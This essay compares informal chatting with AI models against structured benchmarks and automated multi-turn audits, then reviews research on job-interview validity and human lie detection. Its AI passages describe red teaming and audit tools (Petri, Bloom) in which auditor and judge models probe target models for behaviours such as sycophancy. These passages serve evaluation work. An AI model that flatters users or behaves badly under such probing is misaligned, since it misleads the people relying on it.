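# Unstructured conversation and structured evaluation as ways to assess AI models

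## What is being compared, and what would make one method better?

People assess AI models mainly by talking to a model and forming an opinion of it, or by running it through a standard set of tasks and counting the results. Suppose a company releases a new language model. One tester chats with it for an hour, asking about forty questions and letting each answer suggest the next, and comes away thinking the model is quicker than its predecessor but rather too keen to agree. A colleague runs the model on a test suite of 1,000 tasks with an answer key, the same tasks every earlier model was given, and it gets 840 right.

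The hour of chat is *unstructured probing*, in which the tester chooses questions along the way and judges the answers by overall impression. The test suite is *structured evaluation*, in which the tasks, conditions and scoring rules are set beforehand and stay the same for every model. The two methods may give different verdicts, and we need some terms to discuss which to believe. Most of these terms come from psychologists who study hiring, since employers have long had to choose between a free conversation and a fixed list of questions.

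### The parts of structure

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *The Federal Selection Interview*, a report on hiring in the American civil service, describes interview structure as a continuum. At one end is a casual conversation with unplanned questions. At the other, trained interviewers ask every applicant the same job-related questions and score the answers on a scale they prepared in advance. A single continuum is a little too simple, because an interviewer can structure one part of the procedure and leave another unstructured.

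*The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014), a review of the hiring literature, describes the standard ways to divide interview structure into parts. Huffcutt and Arthur (1994) used two parts, how standardized the questions are and how standardized the scoring is. Campion, Palmer and Campion (1997) listed fifteen components. Some concern content, such as asking everyone the same questions or limiting follow-ups. Others concern evaluation, such as rating each answer separately or combining the ratings by a statistical formula instead of in the interviewer's head. In practice, interviews often have some of these components without the others. Levashina and colleagues coded 104 interviews from the research literature of 1997 to 2010 and found that the average interview had about six of the fifteen. About 74% used the same questions for every applicant, but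 only 11% combined the ratings by formula.

For AI models, four parts of an assessment method matter most: who chooses the questions, whether every model gets the same ones, whether scoring follows a written rule, and how separate judgements are combined into one verdict. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) makes similar distinctions. It surveys more than 125 papers and sorts them by protocol and standard of comparison, among other things. A protocol may use a fixed set of tasks, generate new ones by a set procedure, adapt to the system's earlier answers, or let a person steer the exchange live. The scorer may compare an answer with a known correct one, compare it with a rubric (a written description of what earns which mark), or rely on personal judgement alone.

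Five common methods fall in quite different places on these dimensions.

A *benchmark* is a standard task set with a summary score, usually an average. The rationale, according to Burden and colleagues, is that if the test conditions stay constant, differences in the results must come from the systems. A *vibe test* is an informal trial on the tester's own prompts, judged by the tester's own criteria. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines it as testing in which users personalize both what they test and how they judge the responses. Huffcutt and Arthur's division has nearly the same two parts, but concerns how far each is standardized. *Red teaming* is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a model behaves badly.

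On a *public voting leaderboard*, visitors type whatever they like, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for one. According to its *FAQ*, Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons.

The *automated multi-turn audit* is the newest of the five. It uses an investigator agent, an AI system that questions another model over many turns. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three roles in Petri, a widely used tool of this kind. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays everyone in it, a target model responds, and a judge model grades the transcript. Meridian Labs' documentation for *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 ready-made scenario instructions and 38 behaviours for the judge to score from 1 to 10.

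| Method | Who chooses the questions | Same for every model? | Scoring | Combining the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Its designers, in advance | Yes | Usually an answer key | Average over all tasks |
| Vibe test | The tester, to suit their own work | Sometimes | The tester's own criteria, seldom written down | Overall impression |
| Red-team exercise | The red teamers, as they go | Usually not | Mostly human judgement of harm | A list of failures, often the worst ones |
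| Public voting leaderboard | Each visitor | Only within a pair | Each visitor's preference | Statistical formula |
| Automated multi-turn audit | An investigator agent, from written instructions | Same starting instructions, different follow-ups | A judge model with a rubric | Averages, or the share of conversations above a threshold |

Hybrids of the two methods are common. The programmer Simon Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, a question as standard as any benchmark item, but he judges the drawings only by eye. The leaderboard lets people ask any question and vote by any criteria, then ranks the models with a strict formula.

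The tester's chat and the 1,000-task suite differ in all four respects at once. They also differ in the number of questions, forty against a thousand, and Campion and colleagues count asking more questions as a separate component of structure. If the suite predicts a model's later behaviour better than the chat does, that result alone isn't enough to decide whether to use a fixed set of questions, write a rubric, or ask more questions.

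### What "better" means

An assessment is normally used to predict a later outcome, called the *criterion*. For a driving test, a sensible criterion is the new driver's accident record over the following years. For a language model, it might be how often the model's code works inside a company's own software, or how often the model misleads customers. Two testers may disagree about a model simply because they have different criteria in mind.

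*Validity* is how well an assessment measures or predicts what it is meant to. A U.S. Department of Labor guide for employers gives the example of a test of mechanical skill for millwrights, who look after the machines in a mill. An employer can check whether millwrights with high scores also service the machines well. The correlation between scores and performance, written *r*, is the validity coefficient. A coefficient of 0 means that the test has no linear relation to performance, and 1 means that it predicts performance perfectly. As a rule of thumb, the department calls a coefficient above 0.35 "very beneficial" and one below 0.11 unlikely to be useful, and it adds that coefficients rarely exceed 0.40. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in performance that the test accounts for, so even a test with a coefficient of 0.40 accounts for only 16%.

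Evidence for validity can also come from the resemblance between a test's tasks and the work. An employer doesn't need to track employees' later performance to see that a typing test suits a job that is mostly typing. Benchmarks are often justified this way, but whether their tasks are similar enough to the work is a matter of judgement. A correlation with the criterion would be stronger evidence.

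*Reliability* is how far repeated assessments, or different assessors, give the same result. eCampusOntario's *Reliability in Selection Testing* distinguishes consistency over time from consistency among raters, and both apply to models. A model may answer the same question differently on a second run, and two testers may interpret the same answer differently. Poor reliability limits validity because, under the standard assumptions of test theory, an assessment's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If different testers' impressions of the same models correlate at only 0.25, a single tester's impression can have a validity of at most 0.5, however good the questions are. High reliability does not guarantee validity, since a scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is consistent but wrong.

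*Incremental validity* is how much an assessment improves a prediction beyond the information already available. Feeling a child's forehead is a fair way to check for fever, but a parent who has just read a thermometer learns little more by doing it.

The point is easy to miss, so some invented numbers may help. Let a benchmark correlate with the criterion at 0.5 and a tester's impression at 0.4. Alone, the benchmark accounts for 25% of the variation and the impression for 16%. With both in hand, the best linear prediction accounts for

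R² = (*b*² + *i*² − 2*bic*) / (1 − *c*²),

where *b* and *i* are the two validities and *c* is the correlation between benchmark and impression. If *c* is 0.8, the total comes to exactly 25%, and the hour of chat has added nothing. If *c* is 0, the total is 41%. The impression is equally valid in both cases. What changes is whether the tester noticed anything that the benchmark had missed, and a study that reports only the validity of impressions can't settle that.

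### Ranking, estimating and discovering

So far "better" has meant better at prediction, but people want at least three things from an assessment, and each has different requirements.

*Ranking* models means putting them in order, for instance to choose one. An error that shifts every model's score equally doesn't change the order, just as a scale that reads three kilos heavy still ranks a family correctly by weight. The ranking can be wrong when an error affects some models more than others, which is the main argument for giving them all the same tasks. If two models score 84% and 85%, each on its own random set of 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 percentage points. If they share the tasks and tend to fail the same ones (a correlation of 0.7, say), it falls to about 0.9, which is still too large to separate these two models.

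*Estimating* how often something happens is harder, because the estimate has to be close to the true rate. A test that makes the model look better than it is is useless for this, as is a set of questions that doesn't resemble the situations the model will be used in. The number of conversations also matters. If a model gives dangerous advice in 3% of relevant conversations, 1,000 such conversations will usually put the estimate between 2% and 4%, while a tester who holds 40 has roughly a 30% chance of seeing no dangerous advice at all.

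Estimates are also hard to check because nobody knows the true rate of most behaviours, as Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Bloom*. Their tool, Bloom, generates many conversations around one behaviour and reports the share that score at least 7 out of 10 for it. To test the tool, they instructed models to show particular quirks and checked whether the scores rose. This kind of test can show that a measure responds to the behaviour, but not that a reported 12% is the true rate.

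Discovering a problem that nobody had listed takes only one confirmed case, not an average. Reliability also matters much less, because two red teamers who find entirely different failures are more useful together than two who agree. A fixed suite can reveal only failures that one of its tasks triggers and its scoring rule detects.

Conversation isn't necessarily better at finding failures. Suppose a failure occurs in one ordinary exchange in a thousand. Forty ordinary questions have about a 4% chance of exposing it, and a thousand have about a 63% chance. A conversational tester may do better than ordinary questions would by following up odd answers until the model fails, but how often that works is an empirical question.

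The same freedom makes it hard to estimate how common a failure is. Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation and try another line when the target resists, which works very well for finding failures but poorly for measuring their frequency. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend Petri for exploration and Bloom, which leaves out the rewinding, for measurement. The division isn't strict, since Slater and colleagues note that researchers have also built on Petri to measure frequencies. But the better method may well depend on the task, so saying that conversation beats benchmarks, or the reverse, means little without specifying the task.

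### The comparison with hiring

Two writers have compared assessing a model to hiring a person. In early 2024 the essayist Rohit Krishnan, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, listed six things employers look for: basic competence, specialist knowledge, reasoning and tool use, the ability to learn, getting on with colleagues, and the ability to apply all of these on the job. Employers test the first five in the hope of getting the sixth. Krishnan thinks this inference works because people are reasonably alike, so someone who knows accounting standards and can balance a set of books can probably work as an accountant. Nobody has had long enough experience with models to know which of their abilities go together. Krishnan's answer was to "interview" models for each job, with longer conversations and deeper tasks.

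Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, took up the idea in late 2025 in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, published in One Useful Thing. He accepts that vibes may be enough for an individual, but wants organisations to conduct "a rigorous job interview" with realistic tasks, repeated runs and expert graders.

Mollick's interview has a good deal of structure, and Krishnan's combines probing with detailed assessments of particular jobs, so neither writer recommends just an hour of chat. But "interview" can mean either free conversation or a fixed list of questions, and hiring researchers have spent decades measuring how well each predicts performance at work. All their candidates were human, so we can't tell from the analogy alone how much of what they learned about judging people applies to language models.

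## How much better do structured job interviews predict performance, and why?

On average, an interview with fixed questions and fixed scoring predicts job performance about twice as well as a free conversation. The best recent estimates of validity are 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. But hiring researchers have argued over such figures for thirty years, and one reanalysis estimated a higher validity for unstructured interviews. Much of the argument is about how to correct the raw data.

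### The meta-analyses

In their meta-analysis *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (1994), McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues pooled 245 validity coefficients from studies of 86,311 people. They counted an interview as structured if, for example, the employer had specified the questions and acceptable answers in advance and rated the responses for content. In unstructured interviews, different applicants usually got different questions and the interviewer seldom had a formal scoring guide. The estimated validity for job performance was 0.44 for structured interviews (106 coefficients) and 0.33 for unstructured ones (39 coefficients). For performance in training, the estimates were 0.34 for structured interviews and 0.36 for unstructured ones.

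In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave higher figures, 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones, in a summary of selection methods that has been cited thousands of times. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that Schmidt and Hunter took both numbers from the McDaniel collection, but kept only the studies in which supervisors had rated performance specially for research. There was a reason for this, since ordinary appraisals tend to be more lenient, but it left 36 coefficients for structured interviews and only nine for unstructured ones.

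Both pairs of figures are well above the raw correlations. In Schmidt and Hunter's subset, interview ratings correlated with performance at 0.28 on average for structured interviews and 0.21 for unstructured ones. Researchers then made two corrections. The first, for error in the performance ratings, raised the figures to 0.37 and 0.27. It is needed because two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, so even a perfect interview couldn't correlate perfectly with one supervisor's ratings. The second correction, which is the disputed one, adjusts for *range restriction* and raised the figures to 0.51 and 0.38.

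### The dispute over range restriction

Suppose an employer interviews 100 people, hires the 50 with the highest scores, and a year later compares scores with performance, which it can do only for the people it hired. Their scores vary less than those of all the applicants, and this makes the correlation smaller. Similarly, height is a poorer guide to ability among professional basketball players than among everyone who tries out for a school team. The employer wants to know how well the interview sorts applicants, so researchers scale the correlation up, and they scale it up more when the spread of scores has shrunk more. Hiring the top half cuts the standard deviation of the scores to 60% of what it was, so the correction is large.

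To make the correction, researchers need to know how widely scores varied among the applicants, which few studies report. McDaniel and colleagues had this information for 14 studies and applied the average from those to all 245 coefficients.

Sackett and colleagues object that studies of this kind aren't typical. When a study reports applicants' scores, it's usually because the researchers tested applicants, and in many such studies the employer used the scores to decide whom to hire. But most validity studies are *concurrent*, meaning that the researchers interview current employees who were hired by some other method. These employees' interview scores vary almost as much as applicants' scores would. If the earlier hiring method correlated with the interview at 0.5 and the employer hired the top 30%, the standard deviation of interview scores among those hired would still be about 90% of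 that among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues looked for correlations between different selection methods and found none much above 0.5. They conclude that the right correction for a concurrent study usually adds between nothing and 10%, whereas standard practice had been to add about 40%.

Sackett and colleagues therefore dropped the correction wherever they saw no sound basis for it. For the McDaniel data, this left 0.37 for structured interviews and 0.27 for unstructured ones. They then added a newer meta-analysis by Huffcutt and colleagues (2014), which shared only 10 of its 91 studies with the older one. About three quarters of the newer studies were concurrent. They corrected only the rest, and got 0.45 for structured interviews and 0.18 for unstructured ones. The averages across the two meta-analyses, weighted by sample size, are 0.42 and 0.19.

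The gap between structured and unstructured interviews was 0.13 in Schmidt and Hunter's summary and is 0.23 in Sackett and colleagues'. The newer studies widened it, not the change in corrections. In the McDaniel data, dropping the correction for range restriction narrowed the gap from 0.13 to 0.10. Huffcutt's team, who made a very large correction because they assumed that employers in the concurrent studies had hired only 5% of applicants, reported 0.70 for structured interviews and 0.36 for unstructured ones. So if Sackett and colleagues corrected too little, both of their estimates should be higher, but the difference between them wouldn't necessarily be smaller.

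In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (2023), Ones and Viswesvaran called the new conclusions speculations and argued that the vast majority of concurrent estimates need correcting. One of their arguments was that tests of mental ability show about the same raw validity in concurrent studies as in studies of applicants, which suggests that range restriction affects both equally. Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that this comparison combines employers who hired on the test with employers who only recorded the scores. A 1984 review by Schmitt and colleagues separated the two groups and found the lowest validity where employers had used the test, as Sackett and colleagues would expect. Ability tests had an average validity of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in studies of applicants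 where the test played no part in hiring, and 0.26 where it did.

Another group of critics, Oh, Mendoza and Le, described conditions under which a concurrent study can lose much of its range. Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but only if the old hiring method correlates with the new one at more than about 0.7 and the employer hired no more than a tenth of the applicants. They find it implausible that the average study was like this, and where the facts are missing they prefer a small underestimate to a large overestimate. That seems the better choice for interviews, because the old correction rested on so few studies. The true averages may be slightly higher than 0.42 and 0.19. Adding the full 10% would make them 0.46 and 0.21.

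An older paper, *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013), reanalysed the McDaniel data and found no advantage for structured interviews, with an estimated validity of 0.56 for both kinds. It corrected for indirect range restriction using a method that Le and Schmidt (2006) had tested by computer simulation. When an employer selects people on grounds other than the interview, those hired are more alike in ability than the applicants were, but the random error in their interview scores doesn't shrink, and it hides some of this narrowing. Unstructured interviews have more random error, so they hide more of the narrowing and need a larger correction.

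Oh and colleagues then adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to go unpublished. They used trim and fill, a statistical technique that fills in studies that seem to be missing, based on lopsidedness in the published results. This added 19 studies to the 106 on structured interviews and none to the others. The estimate for structured interviews fell to 0.45, well below the 0.56 for unstructured ones.

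| Analysis | Structured | Unstructured | Correction for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDaniel and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.33 | The same for every study |
| Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | 0.51 | 0.38 | The same for every study, research ratings only |
| Oh and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.56 | Larger for less reliable interviews |
| The same, adjusted for publication bias | 0.45 | 0.56 | Larger for less reliable interviews |
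| Sackett and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.19 | Only where they saw a sound basis |

The 0.56 for unstructured interviews depends on the assumption that all the studies had lost about a third of their spread, which Sackett's team disputes. If the spread hardly shrank, there is little to correct. The adjustment for publication bias is a more serious worry because it doesn't depend on that assumption. In the raw McDaniel data, it lowers the average for structured interviews from 0.27 to 0.20, close to the 0.19 for unstructured ones. But Oh and colleagues treat it only as a sensitivity test, because nobody can check whether the missing studies exist. In Huffcutt's newer collection, the raw averages were 0.36 and 0.13, and an adjustment of the same size would leave most of that gap.

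### What a validity of 0.42 is worth

The validity of both kinds of interview varies widely between workplaces. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a lower 80% credibility value for each, which validity should exceed in about 90% of settings. This value is 0.18 for structured interviews and −0.01 for unstructured ones. Validity should exceed the corresponding upper values, 0.66 and about 0.39, in only about 10% of settings. So about one structured interview in ten predicts performance no better than the average unstructured one, and about one unstructured interview in ten doesn't predict it, but a good unstructured interview can predict performance much better than a poor structured one.

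Correlations are hard to picture, and Sackett and colleagues favour presenting them as probabilities or frequencies. One way is to ask how often the higher-rated of two candidates turns out to be the better performer. Assume that ratings and performance jointly follow a normal distribution, and pick two candidates at random. The difference between their ratings and the difference between their later performances then also correlate at *r*. The interview has ranked the pair correctly if both differences have the same sign, and the probability of this is

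P = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. If *r* is 0, P is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. At 0.19 it is about 56%, and at 0.42 it is about 64%. Over a hundred such choices, an employer with a structured interview would make about eight more correct ones than an employer who relied on conversation, and would still get 36 wrong.

| Method | Average validity | Lower 80% credibility value | Chance of ranking two candidates correctly |
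|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |

In a work sample, applicants do part of the job, such as repairing a machine. Schmidt and Hunter had ranked work samples first, at 0.54. Job knowledge tests predict performance almost as well as structured interviews, and their results vary less, so an employer who mainly wants to avoid a useless method might prefer them. Work samples and job knowledge tests suit only applicants who have already learned the work. The estimate for mental ability may be too high for today's jobs, since a newer meta-analysis of studies from this century found 0.23.

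Nearly all of these figures measure job performance by supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues accept that these ratings may leave out parts of good performance, and that researchers know little about what they measure. An employee who charms an interviewer may well charm a supervisor too, in which case some of the validity of interviews comes from both people being impressed by the same manner.

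### What structure changes

Structured interviews usually ask about the job. A situational interview, for example, describes a dilemma and asks what the applicant would do. One published question asks the applicant to choose between winning a coveted award for cutting costs and helping a colleague who will make the company a large profit. McDaniel and colleagues found that situational interviews had higher validity than other interviews about the job, which in turn had higher validity than interviews in which a psychologist tried to judge traits such as dependability. Job knowledge tests also predicted better when they were written for the job in question, with an average raw validity of 0.31, against 0.22 for a wider set that included tests with little bearing on the job. Sackett and colleagues generalize that measures specific to a job tend to predict better than measures of general psychological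 traits.

Every applicant also gets the same questions, though their answers still aren't entirely comparable. Huffcutt and Murphy point out in *Structured interviews* that applicants asked how they dealt with an angry client may describe either their typical performance or their best, and that typical performance is a poor guide to best performance. They suggest that the question should specify which one to describe.

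The third change is to score answers on an *anchored* scale, which is a rubric for the answers to each question. On the question about the angry client, a candidate might earn one point for blaming the client, three for apologizing without fixing anything, and five for finding the cause of the complaint. Without such descriptions, an interviewer can more easily reward a good talker. Huffcutt and Murphy imagine a technically excellent tax accountant who seems distant in the interview and loses the job to a livelier but less capable rival. They warn that careful scales reduce this problem but don't remove it.

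Nobody knows how much each of these changes contributes. Huffcutt and Murphy note that different studies use different elements of structure. Content and procedure also overlap in the data. McDaniel and colleagues classed every situational interview as structured and most psychological interviews as unstructured, so part of the advantage of structured interviews may come from asking about the work. The difference between 0.42 and 0.19 therefore reflects several differences in practice at once, as would a difference in results between an hour's chat with a language model and a suite of 1,000 tasks.

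### How much of the gap is reliability?

Another explanation is that unstructured interviews measure the right things but with more random error. Schmidt and Zimmerman (2004), in *A counterintuitive hypothesis about employment interview validity and some supporting evidence*, tested whether the greater reliability of structured interviews accounts for the whole difference in validity. If it does, correcting statistically for random error in the interview scores should eliminate the difference.

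Schmidt and Zimmerman tested this on four datasets. In one, the difference did disappear. In another, structured interviews still predicted performance better, and in the other two, unstructured interviews did. They call this "mixed support". They also calculated that the average of three or four independent unstructured interviews predicts job performance as well as one structured interview with a single interviewer.

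Some older evidence on panels, reported by McDaniel and colleagues, also suggests that reliability matters. In a 1988 meta-analysis by Wiesner and Cronshaw, unstructured interviews had a raw validity of 0.11 with one interviewer and 0.21 with a panel. Structured interviews had about the same validity with one interviewer (0.35) as with a panel (0.33). Extra judges seem to help mainly when there are no scoring rules to keep a single judge consistent. Separate interviews can average out an applicant's bad day, but a panel can't because it hears only one set of answers.

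The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate. Let each interview have validity *v*, and let any two interviewers' ratings of the same candidates correlate at *r*, which is the reliability of a single interview. When we average *k* interviews, the part of the ratings that the interviewers have in common stays and the rest partly cancels out. The validity of the average is

*v* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)).

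If, for example, a single interview has a reliability of 0.4, averaging four interviews multiplies validity by √(4/2.2), or about 1.35. With Schmidt and Hunter's estimate of 0.38 for the validity of a single unstructured interview, the average of four has a validity of about 0.51, which matches their figure for a structured interview. With Sackett's estimate of 0.19, the average of four has a validity of only about 0.26, and even an unlimited number of interviews would raise it to only 0.30. Averaging could raise validity from 0.19 to 0.42 only if the reliability of a single interview were about 0.2 or lower.

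The gain from averaging depends heavily on the assumed reliability of 0.4. Oh and colleagues put the reliability of an unstructured interview at 0.71 for a full pool of applicants, and with that value four interviews raise validity from 0.38 to only about 0.43. Averaging also helps less when interviewers share a bias. If all four like a fluent talker, their ratings agree more for a reason unrelated to the job, and averaging doesn't remove that bias.

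Several informal opinions can therefore roughly replace one structured interview, but only if the older estimates of validity are right. Under the newer estimates, they recover less than a third of the gap, and the rest must come from something that structured interviews measure and conversations miss.

### Can a conversation make a prediction worse?

All these figures describe how well interviews predict performance on their own, not how much they add to an application form or exam results. Dana, Dawes and Peterson tested that directly in *Belief in the unstructured interview* (2013) by comparing the same people's predictions with and without an interview.

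The interviewers were 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade point average (GPA) for a particular semester. Before the interview, they learned the student's age, subject, year and course schedule. Afterwards, but before predicting, they also received the student's earlier GPA, and the experimenters told them that it was the best statistical predictor at the university. Finally, 68 of them predicted the GPA of another student whom they hadn't interviewed, from the same kind of background information.

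The interviews came in three versions. In the "natural" version, 25 interviewers could ask anything they liked. In the "accurate" version, another 25 could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and the student answered truthfully. The other 26 interviewers had the same restriction, but after a short break halfway through, the student secretly began answering at random.

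The random answers followed a rule that a student could apply in their head. The student answered yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you study every day?" got a yes because E and D are both in the first half. "Do you like your classes?" got a no because Y and C are in different halves.

None of these interviews broke down, although some interviewees had worried that their random answers would give them away. The interviewers didn't find the random interviews any less informative. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated how much they agreed that the interview had given them valuable information for the prediction. The average was 3.00 for accurate interviews, 3.12 for natural ones and 3.31 for random ones. For the statement that they could infer a lot about the person, the averages were 2.72, 2.80 and 2.85, in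 the same order. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Dana and colleagues use the term *sensemaking* for interviewers' ability to make sense of virtually anything an interviewee says. Free questioning makes this easier, because an interviewer who hears a surprising answer can revise their impression of the candidate or ask more questions until the answers fit. Dana and colleagues describe a job candidate who had the wrong starting time and arrived 25 minutes late, believing she was early. One interviewer was impressed by how composed she was despite being late. Nobody asked a question that would have revealed the mistake, and she got the job.

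Predictions were less accurate with an interview than without one. The same people's predictions correlated with students' actual GPAs at 0.31 after an interview and 0.61 without one. Earlier GPA, which the interviewers had in front of them, correlated at 0.65 on its own, so they would have done better to use it as their prediction. The correlation was 0.42 after random interviews, 0.29 after natural ones and 0.20 after accurate ones, but these estimates were too uncertain to show that the three types differed.

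Dana and colleagues attribute the drop to *dilution*, the tendency of uninformative details to weaken people's use of good information. The interviewers still used earlier grades, which correlated with their predictions at between 0.53 and 0.67. But they also took account of many impressions that had little to do with grades, and these pulled their predictions away from the best guide they had.

The interviews with a validity of 0.31 made predictions less accurate, even though that figure is higher than the 0.19 Sackett and colleagues give for unstructured job interviews and would look respectable in a study that measured nothing else. Structured interviews do better on incremental validity. When Sackett and colleagues combined six selection methods in one formula, the structured interview had the largest weight, 0.39 against 0.23 for mental ability, so it must provide a good deal of information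 that the other five lack.

The experiment has clear limits. The interviewers were students with no professional experience, and they were predicting grades, which are easier to measure than job performance. There were only five interviewees, two of whom took part in two different semesters, so all the correlations rest on seven GPAs. Earlier GPA was also an unusually strong predictor, and an employer with no comparable record has less good information for an interview to dilute.

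In a second experiment, another 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight new interviewees, whose earlier grades predicted less well (0.37). Validity was about the same with the interview (0.28) as without it (0.26). Sensemaking appeared again, as the viewers felt that they had learned as much from random interviews as from truthful ones. When the experimenters told them that half the recordings were random and asked them to guess which kind they had seen, 19 of the 32 who had watched a random interview thought it was genuine. The evidence for sensemaking is therefore fairly strong. Dilution appeared in only one of the two experiments, though the pooled data still show a significant loss of accuracy with interviews.

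In 1979 the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had turned them down, largely on impressions from unstructured interviews. Through medical school and the year after, these students did about as well as the others in grades, clinical work and honours, and were no more likely to drop out. This fits the view that the interviews had added little to the school's choices, although it can't show that the interviews made those choices worse.

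People still expect conversation to help. When Dana and colleagues described the first experiment to 169 other students and asked which kind of interview they would want to make accurate predictions, 57% ranked a random interview above no interview. Feeling informed by an interview is a poor sign that a judgment is correct, and people who try to detect lies in interviews have the same problem.

### Formulas, judgement and broken legs

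The student interviewers had a good predictor but did worse than the predictor alone. Psychologists had known of this pattern since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book comparing *clinical* prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence in their head, with *statistical* prediction, in which a formula combines it. The two methods differ in how they combine evidence, however it was collected, so the formula can include an interviewer's rating. According to Dana and colleagues, the large literature since then shows that statistical prediction is nearly always at least as good as clinical judgement.

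One objection is that a formula can't deal with facts its designers never thought of. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it, however accurate it normally is. In hiring, the equivalent might be a remark that shows that an applicant for a job as a night guard can't stay awake after ten. A structured interview may miss this too, because nobody wrote a question about it, but it may come up in a free conversation.

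Meehl replied that if people were good at spotting exceptions like the broken leg that formulas miss, people with the same information would be more accurate than formulas overall, and they aren't. Experts do notice some real exceptions, but they also see exceptions that aren't there, and these false alarms reduce their accuracy at least as much as the real exceptions improve it.

Dana and colleagues accept the evidence but object that Meehl counted all errors equally, when one kind can be much worse than another. Suppose that five of 1,000 applicants have a disqualifying problem that the formula can't detect. An interviewer who talks freely with all 1,000 catches three of the five but also rejects 40 good applicants. The formula makes five errors, while the interviewer makes 42 (two missed problems and 40 wrong rejections). But if hiring one of the five does as much damage as turning away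 100 good applicants, the formula's errors do 500 units of damage and the interviewer's do 240. With these invented numbers, the conversation is worth having whenever a missed problem does more than about 13 times as much damage as a wrong rejection.

So free questioning could be better for finding rare, serious problems even though it is worse for predicting how most people will do. That depends on how many false alarms it produces. If the interviewer wrongly rejected 400 people instead of 40, missing a problem would have to be more than 133 times as harmful as a false alarm for the conversation to be worthwhile. Dana and colleagues doubt that interviewers can tell real warning signs from false ones well enough, given how readily they made sense of random answers. But the experiments measured only how accurately interviewers predicted grades, and none of the interviewees had a rare, serious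 problem to find.

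## How well do people detect lies, and what kind of questioning helps?

An interviewer might hope to notice lies in a free conversation. Psychologists have tested this ability in hundreds of experiments, using statements for which they had *ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of whether each one was a lie. In a typical experiment, students talk about their opinions or something they witnessed, some truthfully and some not. Other people watch the recordings and judge who is lying. They are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

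This average comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special aids or training. The judges recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe people. A few studies reported accuracy of about 70%, but they used small numbers of statements, and Bond and DePaulo think these results were most likely due to chance.

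Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. In 19 studies, lay people and professionals, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and job interviewers, judged the same statements. The lay people did better by 0.025 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and the confidence interval extends to a professional advantage of only about 0.06. Across the wider literature, professionals were slightly more sceptical than lay people but hardly any more accurate.

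Talking to the speaker doesn't seem to help either. Eleven studies compared people who talked with a possible liar to onlookers and found no significant difference in accuracy. But those who talked with the speaker rated them as more honest than the onlookers did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Seeing the speaker added little. Judges who read a transcript were about as accurate as those who watched a recording with sound, while those who watched silent video were right only 50.5% of the time.

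### What an accusation is worth

About half of the statements in these experiments are lies. Where lies are rarer, say 100 in 1,000 statements, an accusation is much less likely to be right, even if people judge the statements as accurately as in the experiments.

| | Judged a lie | Judged true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 47 | 53 | 100 |
| Truths | 351 | 549 | 900 |
| Total | 398 | 602 | 1,000 |

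Only 47 of the 398 accusations, or about 12%, are right. Accusations made at random would be right 10% of the time. The judges accuse 47% of liars and 39% of honest speakers, so an accusation multiplies the odds of a lie by only 47/39, or about 1.2.

Overall accuracy rises from 54% to about 60%, because judges are better at recognizing truths than lies and more of the statements are now true. Someone who called every statement true would score 90% without catching any lies. So an accuracy figure means little without the *base rate*, the share of statements that are lies. The calculation assumes that judges don't become more trusting when lies are rare. If they did, they would make fewer false accusations but also catch fewer lies.

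### Wrong cues or weak cues?

Psychologists have two main explanations for this poor performance. One is that people look for the wrong cues. A survey in 58 countries asked people how they can tell when someone is lying, and in 51 of them the most common answer concerned the liar's gaze. If this explanation is right, training should help a great deal. The other explanation is that the cues are weak, because liars behave so much like honest people that even an ideal observer would have little evidence to use.

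Few cues help people detect lies on their own. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found that many had little or no connection with lying. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists the 26 of these cues that at least ten studies had examined. Only eight differed significantly between lies and truths. Liars gave fewer details and sounded less certain, and these two differences were the largest, at 0.30 standard deviations each, compared with 0.01 for eye contact. If the number of details is normally distributed, someone who judged by that number alone, using the best cut-off, would be right about 56% of the time.

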